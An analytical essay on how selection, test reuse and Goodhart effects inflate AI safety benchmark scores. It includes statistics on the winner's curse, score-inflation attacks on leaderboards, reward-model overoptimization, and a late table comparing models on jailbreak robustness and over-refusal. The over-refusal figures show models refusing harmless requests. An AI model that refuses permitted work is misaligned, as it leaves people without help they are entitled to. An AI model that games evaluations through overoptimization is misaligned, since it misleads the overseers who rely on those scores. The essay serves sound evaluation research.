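Suppose a laboratory has two versions of a model, with true unsafe rates of 1.5% and 5%, and the worse one wins by luck with a measured rate of 2.7%. In percentage points of safe answers, the selective curse is 97.3 − 95 = 2.3, the global curse is 97.3 − 98.5 = −1.2, and the regret is 3.5. Someone who looked only at the global curse would think the score slightly too low, even though the chosen model is more than three times as unsafe as the alternative.

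### Fifty tries at the 400-prompt test

Now suppose that ten laboratories each test five variants on the 400 prompts, and that every variant has a true unsafe rate of 5%. None of them should pass. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0355)^50 = 83.6%

The exact binomial distribution also gives the number of unsafe answers to expect from the luckiest variant:

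| Tries | Expected unsafe answers from the luckiest variant | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 (5.0%) | 3.6% |
| 5, one laboratory's variants | 15.1 (3.8%) | 16.5% |
| 10, one variant from each laboratory | 13.6 (3.4%) | 30.3% |
| 50, all variants | 10.9 (2.7%) | 83.6% |

The best of the fifty looks nearly twice as safe as it is, with 11 unsafe answers instead of the expected 20. The normal approximation gives about 10 (20 − 2.25 × 4.4) because the binomial distribution has a thinner lower tail than the bell curve.

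The 83.6% is best read as what fifty unrelated models would produce, because it assumes independent tries. All fifty variants answer the same prompts, and one laboratory's variants share most of their training, so the effective number of independent tries is smaller than fifty.

The result also depends on the size of the test. With 1,000 prompts, as AILuminate has for each hazard, and the same 3% cutoff, a 5% model passes only 0.13% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the fifty passes falls to about 6%. On AILuminate's full 12,000 prompts, a 5% model would have to do ten standard deviations better than its average to get under 3%, which no plausible number of tries would produce.

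Luck can still help a model that falls just short of the standard. A model with a true rate of 3.2% would pass the 12,000-prompt test about 11% of the time, so it would very probably pass at least once in fifty independent tries. The mistake would be small, though, because the model is only slightly worse than the standard allows. Chance causes the largest errors when tests are short or when a company splits a long test into many small categories and advertises the best ones.

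### The models that happen to pass

A buyer usually wants to know how many of the models that passed are unsafe, which depends on the mix of candidates. Suppose there are 100 candidates, of which 20 have a true unsafe rate of 1.5% (the "safe" models) and 80 have a rate of 5% (the "unsafe" models). A safe model passes the 400-prompt test 99.2% of the time.

With one try each, about 19.8 safe models and 2.8 unsafe ones pass, so 12.5% of passing models are unsafe. If each candidate instead gets five tries (five variants with the same true rate and independent errors) and passes when any variant does, practically all 20 safe candidates pass. An unsafe candidate passes with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0355)^5 = 16.5%, so about 13.2 unsafe ones pass, and the unsafe share rises to 13.2 ÷ 33.2, or 39.8%.

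Retries help almost only the unsafe candidates, because nearly all the safe ones pass on the first try. With ten tries each, 55% of the models that pass are unsafe, and with fifty, 77% are. As tries increase further, this share approaches 80%, the proportion of unsafe models among all candidates, at which point passing is no evidence of safety.

A published score would help the buyer more than knowing only that the model passed. If each model gets one try, a model that gives 6 unsafe answers has less than a 1% chance of being unsafe. At 8 unsafe answers the chance is 4%, and at 12, which still passes, it is 86%. The number of tries would also help. If 12 was the best of five results, the candidate is almost certainly unsafe, since a model that gives unsafe answers 1.5% of the time would hardly ever give 12 or more five times in a row.

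### Why one laboratory can't correct for the field

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false pass below 5% over N tries by holding each try's false-pass chance below 5% ÷ N. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. The correction doesn't require independent errors, but it is stricter than necessary when models resemble each other.

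On the 400-prompt test, the correction lowers the cutoff as the number of tries rises:

| Unsafe answers allowed | Tries corrected for | Chance that one 5% variant passes | Chance that at least one of fifty passes | Chance that one 1.5% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 3.6% | 84% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9% | 38% | 96% |
| 7 | 50 | 0.06% | 3% | 75% |

A laboratory that accounts for its own five variants would allow at most 10 unsafe answers. If all ten laboratories did this, there would still be a 38% chance that at least one unsafe variant passed. Accounting for all fifty tries requires lowering the cutoff to 7, which a laboratory would do only if it knew about the other forty-five.

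Even a laboratory that knew the total could do little by itself. If it adopted the cutoff of 7 while the other nine stayed at 12, the chance that some unsafe variant passed would fall only from 84% to 80%. The laboratory would also fail a quarter of its own safe models, a loss its rivals would avoid, so it would have little reason to go first.

A hospital deciding whether to buy one particular chatbot can reasonably ignore other companies' tries, because a rival's failed variants don't affect whether that chatbot is safe. If each company corrected for its own five tries, the unsafe share among the 100 candidates would be 15.6%, close to the 12.5% for a single try. The hospital does have to trust the company's count of its tries. This reasoning is much weaker for a buyer who takes the model at the top of the table, because all fifty variants competed for that place. It also doesn't help a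 regulator who wants to keep every unsafe model off the market.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants even one company has tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, before releasing Llama 4, and could choose which score to publish. The researchers also entered two identical copies of another model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between the copies, so luck alone can move a model several places.

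Finance has the same difficulty with backtests, which measure how an investment strategy would have performed on past prices. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, point out that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors can't judge how much of a good result is overfitting. In safety testing, companies would also have to agree on what counts as a try. A new training run clearly does, but a laboratory might also change the model's instructions, adjust a filter, or rerun the test because something looked wrong. Each of these can produce a different score, and without disclosure rules a company could honestly leave some of them out of its count.

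### What shrinkage would need to know

Shrinkage doesn't require counting tries, but it does require the average true safety of the candidates, the variance of their true safety, and the variance of the error. The number of prompts gives a good idea of the chance error. The other quantities describe a population of models that are mostly never released, and the published models are a poor sample of it because companies publish the ones that did well.

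The estimate also depends on how true rates are distributed across the population. In the 100-candidate example, the average true rate is 4.3% and k is about 0.66, so the normal formula estimates a true rate of about 3.4% for a model with 12 unsafe answers. The exact calculation gives 4.5%, so the formula makes a model that is worse than the average candidate look better than average. The formula fails because the true rates fall into two groups instead of following a bell curve, and a result of 12 is much more typical of the unsafe group.

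Some participants in the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* were uneasy about such corrections. One argued that the adjusted figure still depends on prior estimates and could hide old mistakes instead of removing them. This is a risk for safety scores, because an optimistic company could assume that its models are good on average and so barely shrink a lucky score.

*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) investigates a way to estimate the correction from the scores themselves. If f(z) is the density of scores around z, the formula is

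E[true value | score z] = z + σ² × (slope of ln f at z)

When scores follow a bell curve, this reduces to the shrinkage formula. It doesn't require guessing the distribution of true values, but it does require many more scores than one laboratory with five variants has. Pooling the field's published scores isn't enough either. If companies publish only the best of several tries, the published scores have a different density from the scores of single tries, so the slope is wrong.

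Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulations and found that none was best in every case. The uncorrected score did best when the options differed a lot. When the options were similar, the best method was cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another. Anyone choosing a correction for a safety benchmark would therefore need some idea of how much the models differ, which is part of what the benchmark is meant to measure. A correction can also add so much variance that it is no longer clear whether the winner beats the existing option.

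New data is the most dependable remedy for chance error. Garrabrant's 2017 essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, recommends using one measure to choose and a second, with independent error, to estimate the value of the choice. In the 100-candidate example with five tries each, suppose that every candidate that passed has to pass again on 400 new prompts. If each gets one attempt, about 19.8 safe candidates and 0.5 unsafe ones would remain, and the unsafe share would fall from 39.8% to 2.3%. If each could enter five variants again, the unsafe share would be about 10%.

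## Why has heavy reuse of test sets done less damage than theory predicts?

Researchers have tuned models to a few famous test sets for years, yet checks on fresh data found little sign that this reuse had inflated the scores. This is probably because most of the test sets were large, the competing models were similar, and people didn't exploit the scores in the most damaging way. These findings are the strongest evidence against the inflation argument. They are reassuring about large safety benchmarks that rank models, but much less so about a test of a few hundred prompts with a pass mark.

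### How much error theory allows

Suppose developers choose k models without looking at the test and then score all of them on the same n items. For any one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score misses its true rate by ε or more to 2 exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Holding this total at a fixed small value and solving for ε gives an error that grows like

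√(log k ÷ n)

In practice, developers see how earlier models scored and design the next ones accordingly, so the later models depend on the test items and the inequality no longer applies to them.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, used a simple attack to show how harmful this can be. A contestant who knows nothing about a set of yes/no questions submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each surviving sheet leans very slightly toward the right answers on the scored questions, and the vote adds up these small leans. The final score then exceeds the truth by an amount that grows like

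√(k ÷ n)

With 400 questions and 1,000 random answer sheets, the best single sheet scores about 58%, while the majority vote scores about 81%. Both would score 50% on new questions.

For k = 1,000, the two formulas give these errors, in percentage points:

| Test items, n | Models fixed in advance | Worst adaptive reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (ImageNet) | 1.2 | 14 |
| 12,000 (AILuminate's official set) | 2.4 | 29 |
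| 1,000 (one AILuminate hazard) | 8.3 | 100 |
| 400 | 13 | over 100 |

The formulas leave out constants, so the figures only indicate scale. Still, if ordinary research came anywhere near the worst case, a benchmark would become useless after a few thousand models.

### Fresh images for two old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks after almost a decade of competition on them. In ImageNet, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and in CIFAR-10 it sorts tiny pictures into ten. The researchers repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to pick the ones that matched each category. For CIFAR-10, two graduate students on the team did the original labelers'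 job. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Models from across the decade all did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. This looks like the damage that theory predicts, but the models kept almost the same order. On ImageNet, a straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model with 75% on the old images would score about 63.1% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would score about 68.6%, so a five-point lead becomes 5.5 points. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more than the older ones, because their designers had more time to adapt to the old images. The newer models actually lost slightly less. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the old test set corresponded to an even larger gain on the new one, 1.69 points.

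Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. To test this, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how often workers had picked each photograph as a match for its category. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version that best matched the original's selection rates, 3.2 points lower on a version with photographs picked more often, and 2.1 points higher on the version with those picked most often. A detail of the data cleaning could therefore account for the whole drop.

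The design can't rule out overfitting from reuse that inflated all the models' scores by roughly the same amount, because that would leave the order and the slope intact. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require a test set drawn at random from the same pool as the original.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, randomly splits the test data in most contests into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest, but they see their private scores, which decide the winner, only after it closes. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests and used the gap to estimate the damage from reuse.

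Researchers found little overfitting in contests that reused test sets heavily. One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions, scored on 3,171 public examples. With that many submissions and examples, the theoretical error bound is about 5.6 points for models fixed in advance and more than 100 points for models adapted to earlier scores. Among the top tenth of submissions, private scores were about one point higher than public scores. In an insurance contest with 24,532 submissions, the gap was similar in size, but the public scores were higher, as overfitting would predict.

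Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions in each of 34 contests that used plain accuracy. Most averages lay within two points of zero, with about as many below as above. The five contests with larger gaps all had tiny test sets or splits that weren't random. One had 209 public examples, another had 90, and a third used brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

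The best-scoring submissions in the four largest contests showed signs of mild overfitting. Their public and private scores differed by more than random splitting would usually produce, although the effect was typically below one point. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also found that public and private scores generally move together, with large differences in some contests.

Because the splits were random, the Kaggle results also bear on the question the ImageNet study left open. The gaps weren't mostly positive, which suggests that reuse didn't usually inflate everyone's score by a constant amount, at least in contests that lasted months instead of a decade.

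### Why similar models wear out a test more slowly

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, explain part of the difference between theory and practice by the similarity of competing models. They took 66 ImageNet models and, for each of the 2,145 possible pairs, measured the share of images on which both models were right or both were wrong. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, that share would be

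μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

Averaged over the pairs, this comes to 0.62. The actual average was 0.85.

The usual calculation estimates the chance that at least one model gets a misleading score by adding up every model's separate chance. This total is too high when misleading scores coincide, as they often do among similar models. Mania and colleagues therefore start with a reference model and suppose that its score is close to its true accuracy. If another model agrees with it on 85% of the images, their scores can differ only because of the other 15%, so the second model is unlikely to have a misleading score when the reference doesn't. The improved calculation adds the reference model's chance of a misleading score to each other model's much smaller chance of having one when the reference doesn't.

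With 50,000 images and a true accuracy of 75.6%, the usual calculation allows 257,397 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity between the models raises the limit to roughly a million. The limit rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every model gets certain easy images right and that the models err independently on the rest. Mania and colleagues found that all 66 models got the same 27.8% of the images right, but that the models don't err independently on the harder images, so the assumption is only approximate.

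These figures are high mostly because ImageNet is large, since even the usual calculation allows a quarter of a million models. The calculations also assume that developers chose the models before seeing any test results. For adaptive reuse, Mania and colleagues prove a tighter limit that applies if a fairly small set of representative models can stand in for everything an analyst might have tried. They don't show that this condition holds for the whole ImageNet community, but their evidence on adaptive search is encouraging. Twenty models from an automated search guided by earlier results agreed on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent.

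### Many classes and attention only to records

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that reuse can inflate scores less when each question has more possible answers. The majority-vote attack works well on yes/no questions because a random guess is right half the time, so an attacker learns something about the answers from each score. With 1,000 categories, a random guess is nearly always wrong, so the attacker learns much less. For k models tested on n questions with m categories, they prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no attack can inflate a score by more than the larger of √(k ÷ mn) and k ÷ n. For 1,000 models on ImageNet that is about 2 points, compared with 14 for yes/no questions. Most safety benchmarks label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they don't have this protection.

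Another explanation is that researchers may learn little about the test set from most scores. The Ladder, a leaderboard method that Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, shows a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Other submissions reveal almost nothing about the test items, so the error stays close to that for models fixed in advance. Researchers who build on the current record and ignore failed attempts effectively follow the same rule without being required to.

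This protection has limits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test sample is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the rule protects much less when a benchmark measures several things at once. A new model can then be the best at one task, or under one way of weighting the tasks, without being the best overall, so many more submissions count as records. The test needs to grow only with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but it has to grow with √k, as in the worst adaptive case, once that number reaches some multiple of log k.

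They also attacked four real language-model benchmarks, using published results for each question. The attack picks two existing models and creates thousands of "routers", each of which sends every question to one of the two at random. It keeps the routers that scored well and combines their choices by vote to decide where to send each question. When the attacker saw a score only if a router set a new overall record, the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw the results for each task whenever no earlier entry had matched or beaten the router on all of them. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions.

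The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development resembles it. But safety benchmarks commonly report results in several parts, as HELM Safety and AILuminate do, and a developer who sees the result for each part gets the kind of feedback that makes overfitting easier.

### Similar models share their luck

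Similarity limits the winner's curse because models that fail on the same items also tend to be lucky on the same items. To see how much this matters, split each model's chance error into a shared part and a part of its own:

e_i = √ρ × s + √(1 − ρ) × u_i

Here s is the same for every model, u_i is independent for each, and both have the standard deviation σ of the whole error. The number ρ is the correlation between two models' errors. Since every model gets the same s, it can't help one model beat another. The expected luck of the best of N equally good models therefore falls from σ × E_N, the earlier formula, to

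√(1 − ρ) × σ × E_N

If two models each get 24.4% of images wrong, and are both right or both wrong on 85% of images, the correlation ρ between their errors is about 0.6. Among fifty such models, the best score is expected to benefit from luck by about 1.4σ, compared with 2.25σ if their errors were independent. Eight models with independent errors would also give about 1.4σ.

With the same ρ, the chance that at least one of the fifty unsafe variants in the earlier example passes the 400-prompt test is about one third, compared with 84% if their errors were independent.

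However, the average number of unsafe variants that pass is the same in both cases, 50 × 3.55% or about 1.8, because each variant still has the same chance of passing. With independent errors, about two variants typically pass when any do. With ρ at 0.6, it is less common for any to pass, but when some do, the average is five or six. A buyer who sees that many models pass would probably take it as confirmation that they are safe, although all of them benefited from the same lucky choice of prompts.

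Averaging doesn't remove this luck either. The average of fifty scores has an error of 0.14σ if the scores are independent, but 0.78σ if ρ is 0.6. The shared part s acts like the common error c as long as the field keeps the same prompts.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found a pattern on Kaggle that fits this account. Burtch mainly studied whether AI coding assistants make contestants' work more alike, using 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The code's wording did become more alike. For example, by May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a random seed, an arbitrary starting number, used 42 at least once. The contestants' general approaches did not become measurably more alike.

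In an appendix, Burtch compares the similarity of submissions with the collective drop from public to private scores in 129 contests. To keep the measurements separate, he calculated similarity from teams that had published their code and the drop from teams that hadn't. Severe collective drops were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar submissions, but the typical contest in that group did no worse than a typical contest with diverse submissions. In the statistical models, similarity was not significantly related to the median drop but was clearly related to the drops at the 80th and 90th percentiles. Shared luck would produce roughly this pattern, since it makes extreme outcomes for the group more likely without changing the typical one.

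Burtch rightly describes the result as an association, not a causal effect. Most of the variation in similarity comes from differences between the contests' tasks, and some tasks may lead to both similar solutions and unstable scores. The listed adjustments cover the number of teams, the prize, the year and the contest's description, but not the size of the test set, which explained several of the large gaps that Roelofs and colleagues found. The analysis in the appendix also can't separate the effect of similar wording from that of similar approaches, because neither effect is significant once both are in the model.

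### Does the comfort carry over to safety?

The evidence that reused test sets have held up well is most relevant to a benchmark like AILuminate, whose official test set is hidden and larger than the minimum size that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. But AILuminate's results for a single hazard rest on only 1,000 prompts, and many safety tests are smaller still.

Rare failures make a small test even less informative. A model with a 24.4% error rate makes about 12,200 mistakes on ImageNet's 50,000 images, and chance typically changes that count by less than 1%. For a model with a 5% unsafe rate on the 400-prompt test, chance typically changes the count by 22%, and about 30% of the time the score will be off by more than one percentage point. By the standard that Mania and colleagues apply to ImageNet, the test is too small to measure even one model, however similar its rivals are. A larger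 test can have the same problem if it allows very few failures. AILuminate's top grade allows only 12 bad replies, and chance would typically change a count of 12 by nearly 30%.

The 13-point error in the table overstates the danger for such a test, because the formula allows for models that fail half the time. If 1,000 unrelated models all had a true unsafe rate of 5%, the luckiest would give seven or eight unsafe answers to 400 prompts, a rate of about 1.9%. The error is about three points, but the measured rate would be less than half the true one.

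Pass marks are a more basic obstacle because the replications mainly preserved the ranking of models. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place on the new images, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A rule that set a maximum error rate of 3% would have passed it on the old images and failed it on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the rise to harder images rather than reuse, but a hospital that relied on the 3% figure would be misled either way.

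*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems on why benchmarks have worked, concludes that their main scientific product is rankings rather than scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that some researchers have responded to test reuse by claiming only that one model is better than another. A regulator who has to decide whether any of the models is safe enough needs more than that comparison.

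Grades relative to a reference system, like most of AILuminate's, should change less on a harder set of prompts than grades based on fixed limits, because the harder prompts affect the reference too. Relative results can still shift. One older CIFAR-10 model made 4.4 times as many errors as the best model on the original images, but 3.4 times as many on the new ones.

Even the rankings may be less stable for language models. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with exams made for humans, cites evidence that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. ImageNet models mostly met that condition, but language models train on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know how much of it resembles the test. The Max Planck essay compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed harder than a better one.

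Kaggle contestants also have a reason not to overfit, because the private score decides who wins. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data, one team used a partly automatic procedure to adjust its settings and raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth. A company that tuned a model to a public safety benchmark in the same way would face no such correction unless somebody later tested the model on prompts the company hadn't seen.

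## What happens when every developer pushes its score to the top of the scale?

When every developer's score is close to perfect, small improvements in the score have little connection with safety, and more tuning can make some models worse. A near-perfect score limits how often a model is likely to fail on prompts like those in the test, but not on other prompts. The damage from further tuning depends largely on how often the score is wrong by a very large amount.

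### Two ways for a score to fail at the extreme

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) divides extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency, where a neglected factor grows large at the extreme, and regime change, where the old relationship breaks down past a threshold.

A judge's false alarms are an example of model insufficiency. Suppose an automatic judge catches every unsafe reply but also flags 0.5% of safe ones. If a model's true unsafe rate is 10%, the judge flags about 10.5% of its replies, and 96% of those flags are correct. If the true rate is 0.1%, the judge flags about 0.6% of replies, and five out of six flags are mistakes. A developer who keeps tuning the second model mostly trains it to avoid safe replies that the judge wrongly flags, such as frank answers about drug doses. Even a perfectly safe model would miss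 AILuminate's "Excellent" grade under this judge, because the judge would flag 0.5% of its replies and the grade allows at most 0.1%.

Test prompts that disguise a harmful request provide an example of regime change. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability threshold for some of these prompts. A model below the threshold gives a harmless reply only because it doesn't understand the request. A model above it understands and may comply, unless its safety training covered such disguises. Models cross this threshold as they become more capable, whether or not developers tune them to the benchmark.

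False alarms gradually come to dominate, so a developer who checks the judge's mistakes at several score levels can see the problem coming. Such checks can't predict a regime change, because all the data from below the threshold fit the old relationship. Demski and Garrabrant liken regressional Goodhart to interpolation, which estimates values within the range of the data, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which estimates values outside it.

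### Why the largest errors matter most

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the familiar model in which a score M is the goal G plus an error. As selection becomes stricter, what happens to G among the top-scoring candidates depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose that models' true safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a randomly chosen model averages 0.5. The errors are independent of true safety and have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The average true safety of the selected models is then:

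| Models selected by score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

When errors are normally distributed, large errors are so rare that a very high score still requires high safety. Stricter selection keeps helping, though by less and less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

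If errors are exponentially distributed, raising the cutoff eventually stops helping. Beyond that point, a given increase reduces every model's chance of passing by the same proportion, whether the model is safe or not, so the mix of models that pass stays the same.

The power-law column uses errors with a heavy tail, in which an error ten times as large is a thousand times rarer. Enormous errors are still common enough that a top score is mostly a sign of one. Average safety peaks at about the top 8% and then falls back toward 0.5, the average without any selection. Past the peak, models with higher scores are less safe on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, and they call it a weak one when selecting for higher scores is merely useless.

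Selecting the highest-scoring model becomes stricter as more developers compete. The top scorer among 1,000 models is roughly a top-0.1% choice, so if errors in the scores follow a power law, a buyer who picks the leader of a crowded field could end up with a worse model than one who picks at random from the top 10%.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between score and goal is ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). That fraction is 48% for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. The rule is too cautious for the example above, where ρ is 0.96, because it sets the limit at about the top 30%, while safety keeps improving until about the top 8%. Still, a correlation of 0.96 would reassure most people, and they couldn't tell from it where safety peaks.

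These results assume that errors are unrelated to true safety. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that if the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises as selection gets stricter. They call this case benign because the score becomes less informative without harming the goal.

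The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example. The largest errors there occur mainly in candidates with the lowest G, so a candidate with an extreme score is almost certainly a bad one, and G falls toward its minimum instead of its average. G falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because an enormous error then requires an even lower G. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for this outcome and would call the power-law column above "weak".

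Nobody has established which case describes safety benchmarks. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, but the harm from a rare catastrophic reply has no such limit. If the goal has a long tail of terrible outcomes that barely affect the score, the difference between score and goal also has a long tail, and the worst models have the largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise this possibility but call their discussion speculative, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

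### Overoptimization in an experiment

The best-known experiment on this subject, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used GPT-3 models. Its automatic graders were reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

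One method generated n answers and kept the one that the small grader liked best. Quality, as judged by the large grader, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a similar curve with log d in place of d in the parentheses.

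They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the grader's training data, the grader may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger graders had a smaller β, so it took more optimization before quality fell.

The experiment also tested a penalty for moving far from the original model, but the penalty did not measurably improve quality at a given distance. Later theory suggests a reason. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that if a grader's errors are heavy-tailed, there is always some model with an arbitrarily high graded reward, a small penalty and low true quality.

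A reward model scores every answer during training, whereas a developer may run a public safety benchmark only a few times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about developers that train on a benchmark's practice prompts than about those that only report a score.

### Crossing a threshold together

In Manheim's model of group overoptimization, several developers could together cause an extremal failure that none of them would cause alone. Each agent i raises a shared metric by an amount α_i. The metric tracks the goal up to a threshold a, beyond which raising it further harms the goal. Every α_i is smaller than a, but their sum is larger.

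Suppose that a is 10 and that ten laboratories each raise the metric by 1.2 points. For simplicity, suppose also that the goal rises one point for each point of the metric up to 10 and falls one point for each point after that. The first eight laboratories raise both the metric and the goal from 0 to 9.6. The ninth raises the metric to 10.8 and lowers the goal to 9.2, and the tenth raises the metric to 12 and lowers the goal to 8. If each laboratory had raised the metric by only 1 point, the goal would have reached 10.

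A laboratory that tested its own change in isolation would correctly find that the metric and the goal rose together. Any of the first eight laboratories would find the same even after the others had acted. Manheim also describes a harsher version, in which the outcome collapses once the total passes the threshold and no agent can see the others' contributions. In Manheim's example of overfishing, each group sees only its local catch, but the whole fish population collapses once the total catch across regions is too large.

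The comparison with AI developers is weak in one respect, because they don't share a stock of safety the way fishing fleets share fish. If OpenAI tunes its model to a benchmark, Google's model doesn't change. The effects of tuning add up across companies only if something carries them from one company's models to another's. Published safety data could do this, and so could shared methods, since xAI's refusal training resembles OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models.

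Partial sharing makes the threshold much harder to reach. Suppose each laboratory's model gets the full effect of its own 1.2 points and a fraction s of the effect of the other nine. To pass 10, the model needs

1.2 + s × 9 × 1.2 > 10

so s must exceed 81%. With s at 30%, the total is only 4.4. If the ten laboratories are at all independent in how they train, the threshold has to be much lower for the group effect to matter.

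There is some evidence that training on another model's outputs can make a model less robust. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. On a test of resistance to small misleading changes in ordinary language tasks, the original scored 56.9 out of 100 and the retrained version scored 2.6. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B also deteriorated sharply after such training. The effect depends heavily on the training method, since another method, IDA, did only moderate damage to the Llama model and made the Qwen model more robust. The comparison shows that one developer's model can affect the robustness of models built on another's. It doesn't show a threshold, or effects that add up across many developers.

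### High safety scores that don't carry over

The theory predicts that a high score on one safety test may say little about behavior that the test leaves out. Deniz and colleagues tested this on a large scale in August 2026. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results under nine headings, each scored out of 100. Their "safety alignment" tests check whether a model handles harmful content properly, "jailbreak robustness" covers attempts to get around its safeguards, and "over-refusal" measures how well it answers harmless requests that sound risky. A selection from the 20 models with the best overall scores shows how far these can diverge:

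| Model | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3 | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.4 | 51.8 | 91.5 |
| Claude 4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 79.6 |

Among those 20 models, 14 from seven developers scored between 93 and 99.3 on safety alignment but between 47 and 98.5 on jailbreak robustness. A safety alignment score near the top of the scale therefore hardly helps a buyer predict how well a model will resist deliberate misuse. A low score doesn't necessarily mean weak resistance either, since the Qwen3.5 models were among the weakest of the 20 on safety alignment but the strongest on jailbreak robustness.

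The over-refusal column shows another downside of pushing the score up. Claude 3.5 had the best safety alignment score of the 20 models but refused about a third of the harmless requests. Across all the models, those with higher safety alignment tended to do slightly worse on over-refusal (a correlation of −0.22), and the link was stronger for jailbreak robustness (−0.39). Both correlations are weak, and GPT-4o did well on both safety alignment and over-refusal, so developers don't have to give up one for the other.

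Scores also varied among categories of the same test, with an average gap between a model's best and worst categories of 47.0 points in the jailbreak tests and 16.8 points in the safety alignment tests. Deniz and colleagues interpret this as "behavioral overfitting", meaning that models learn to refuse familiar kinds of risk without learning a general principle.

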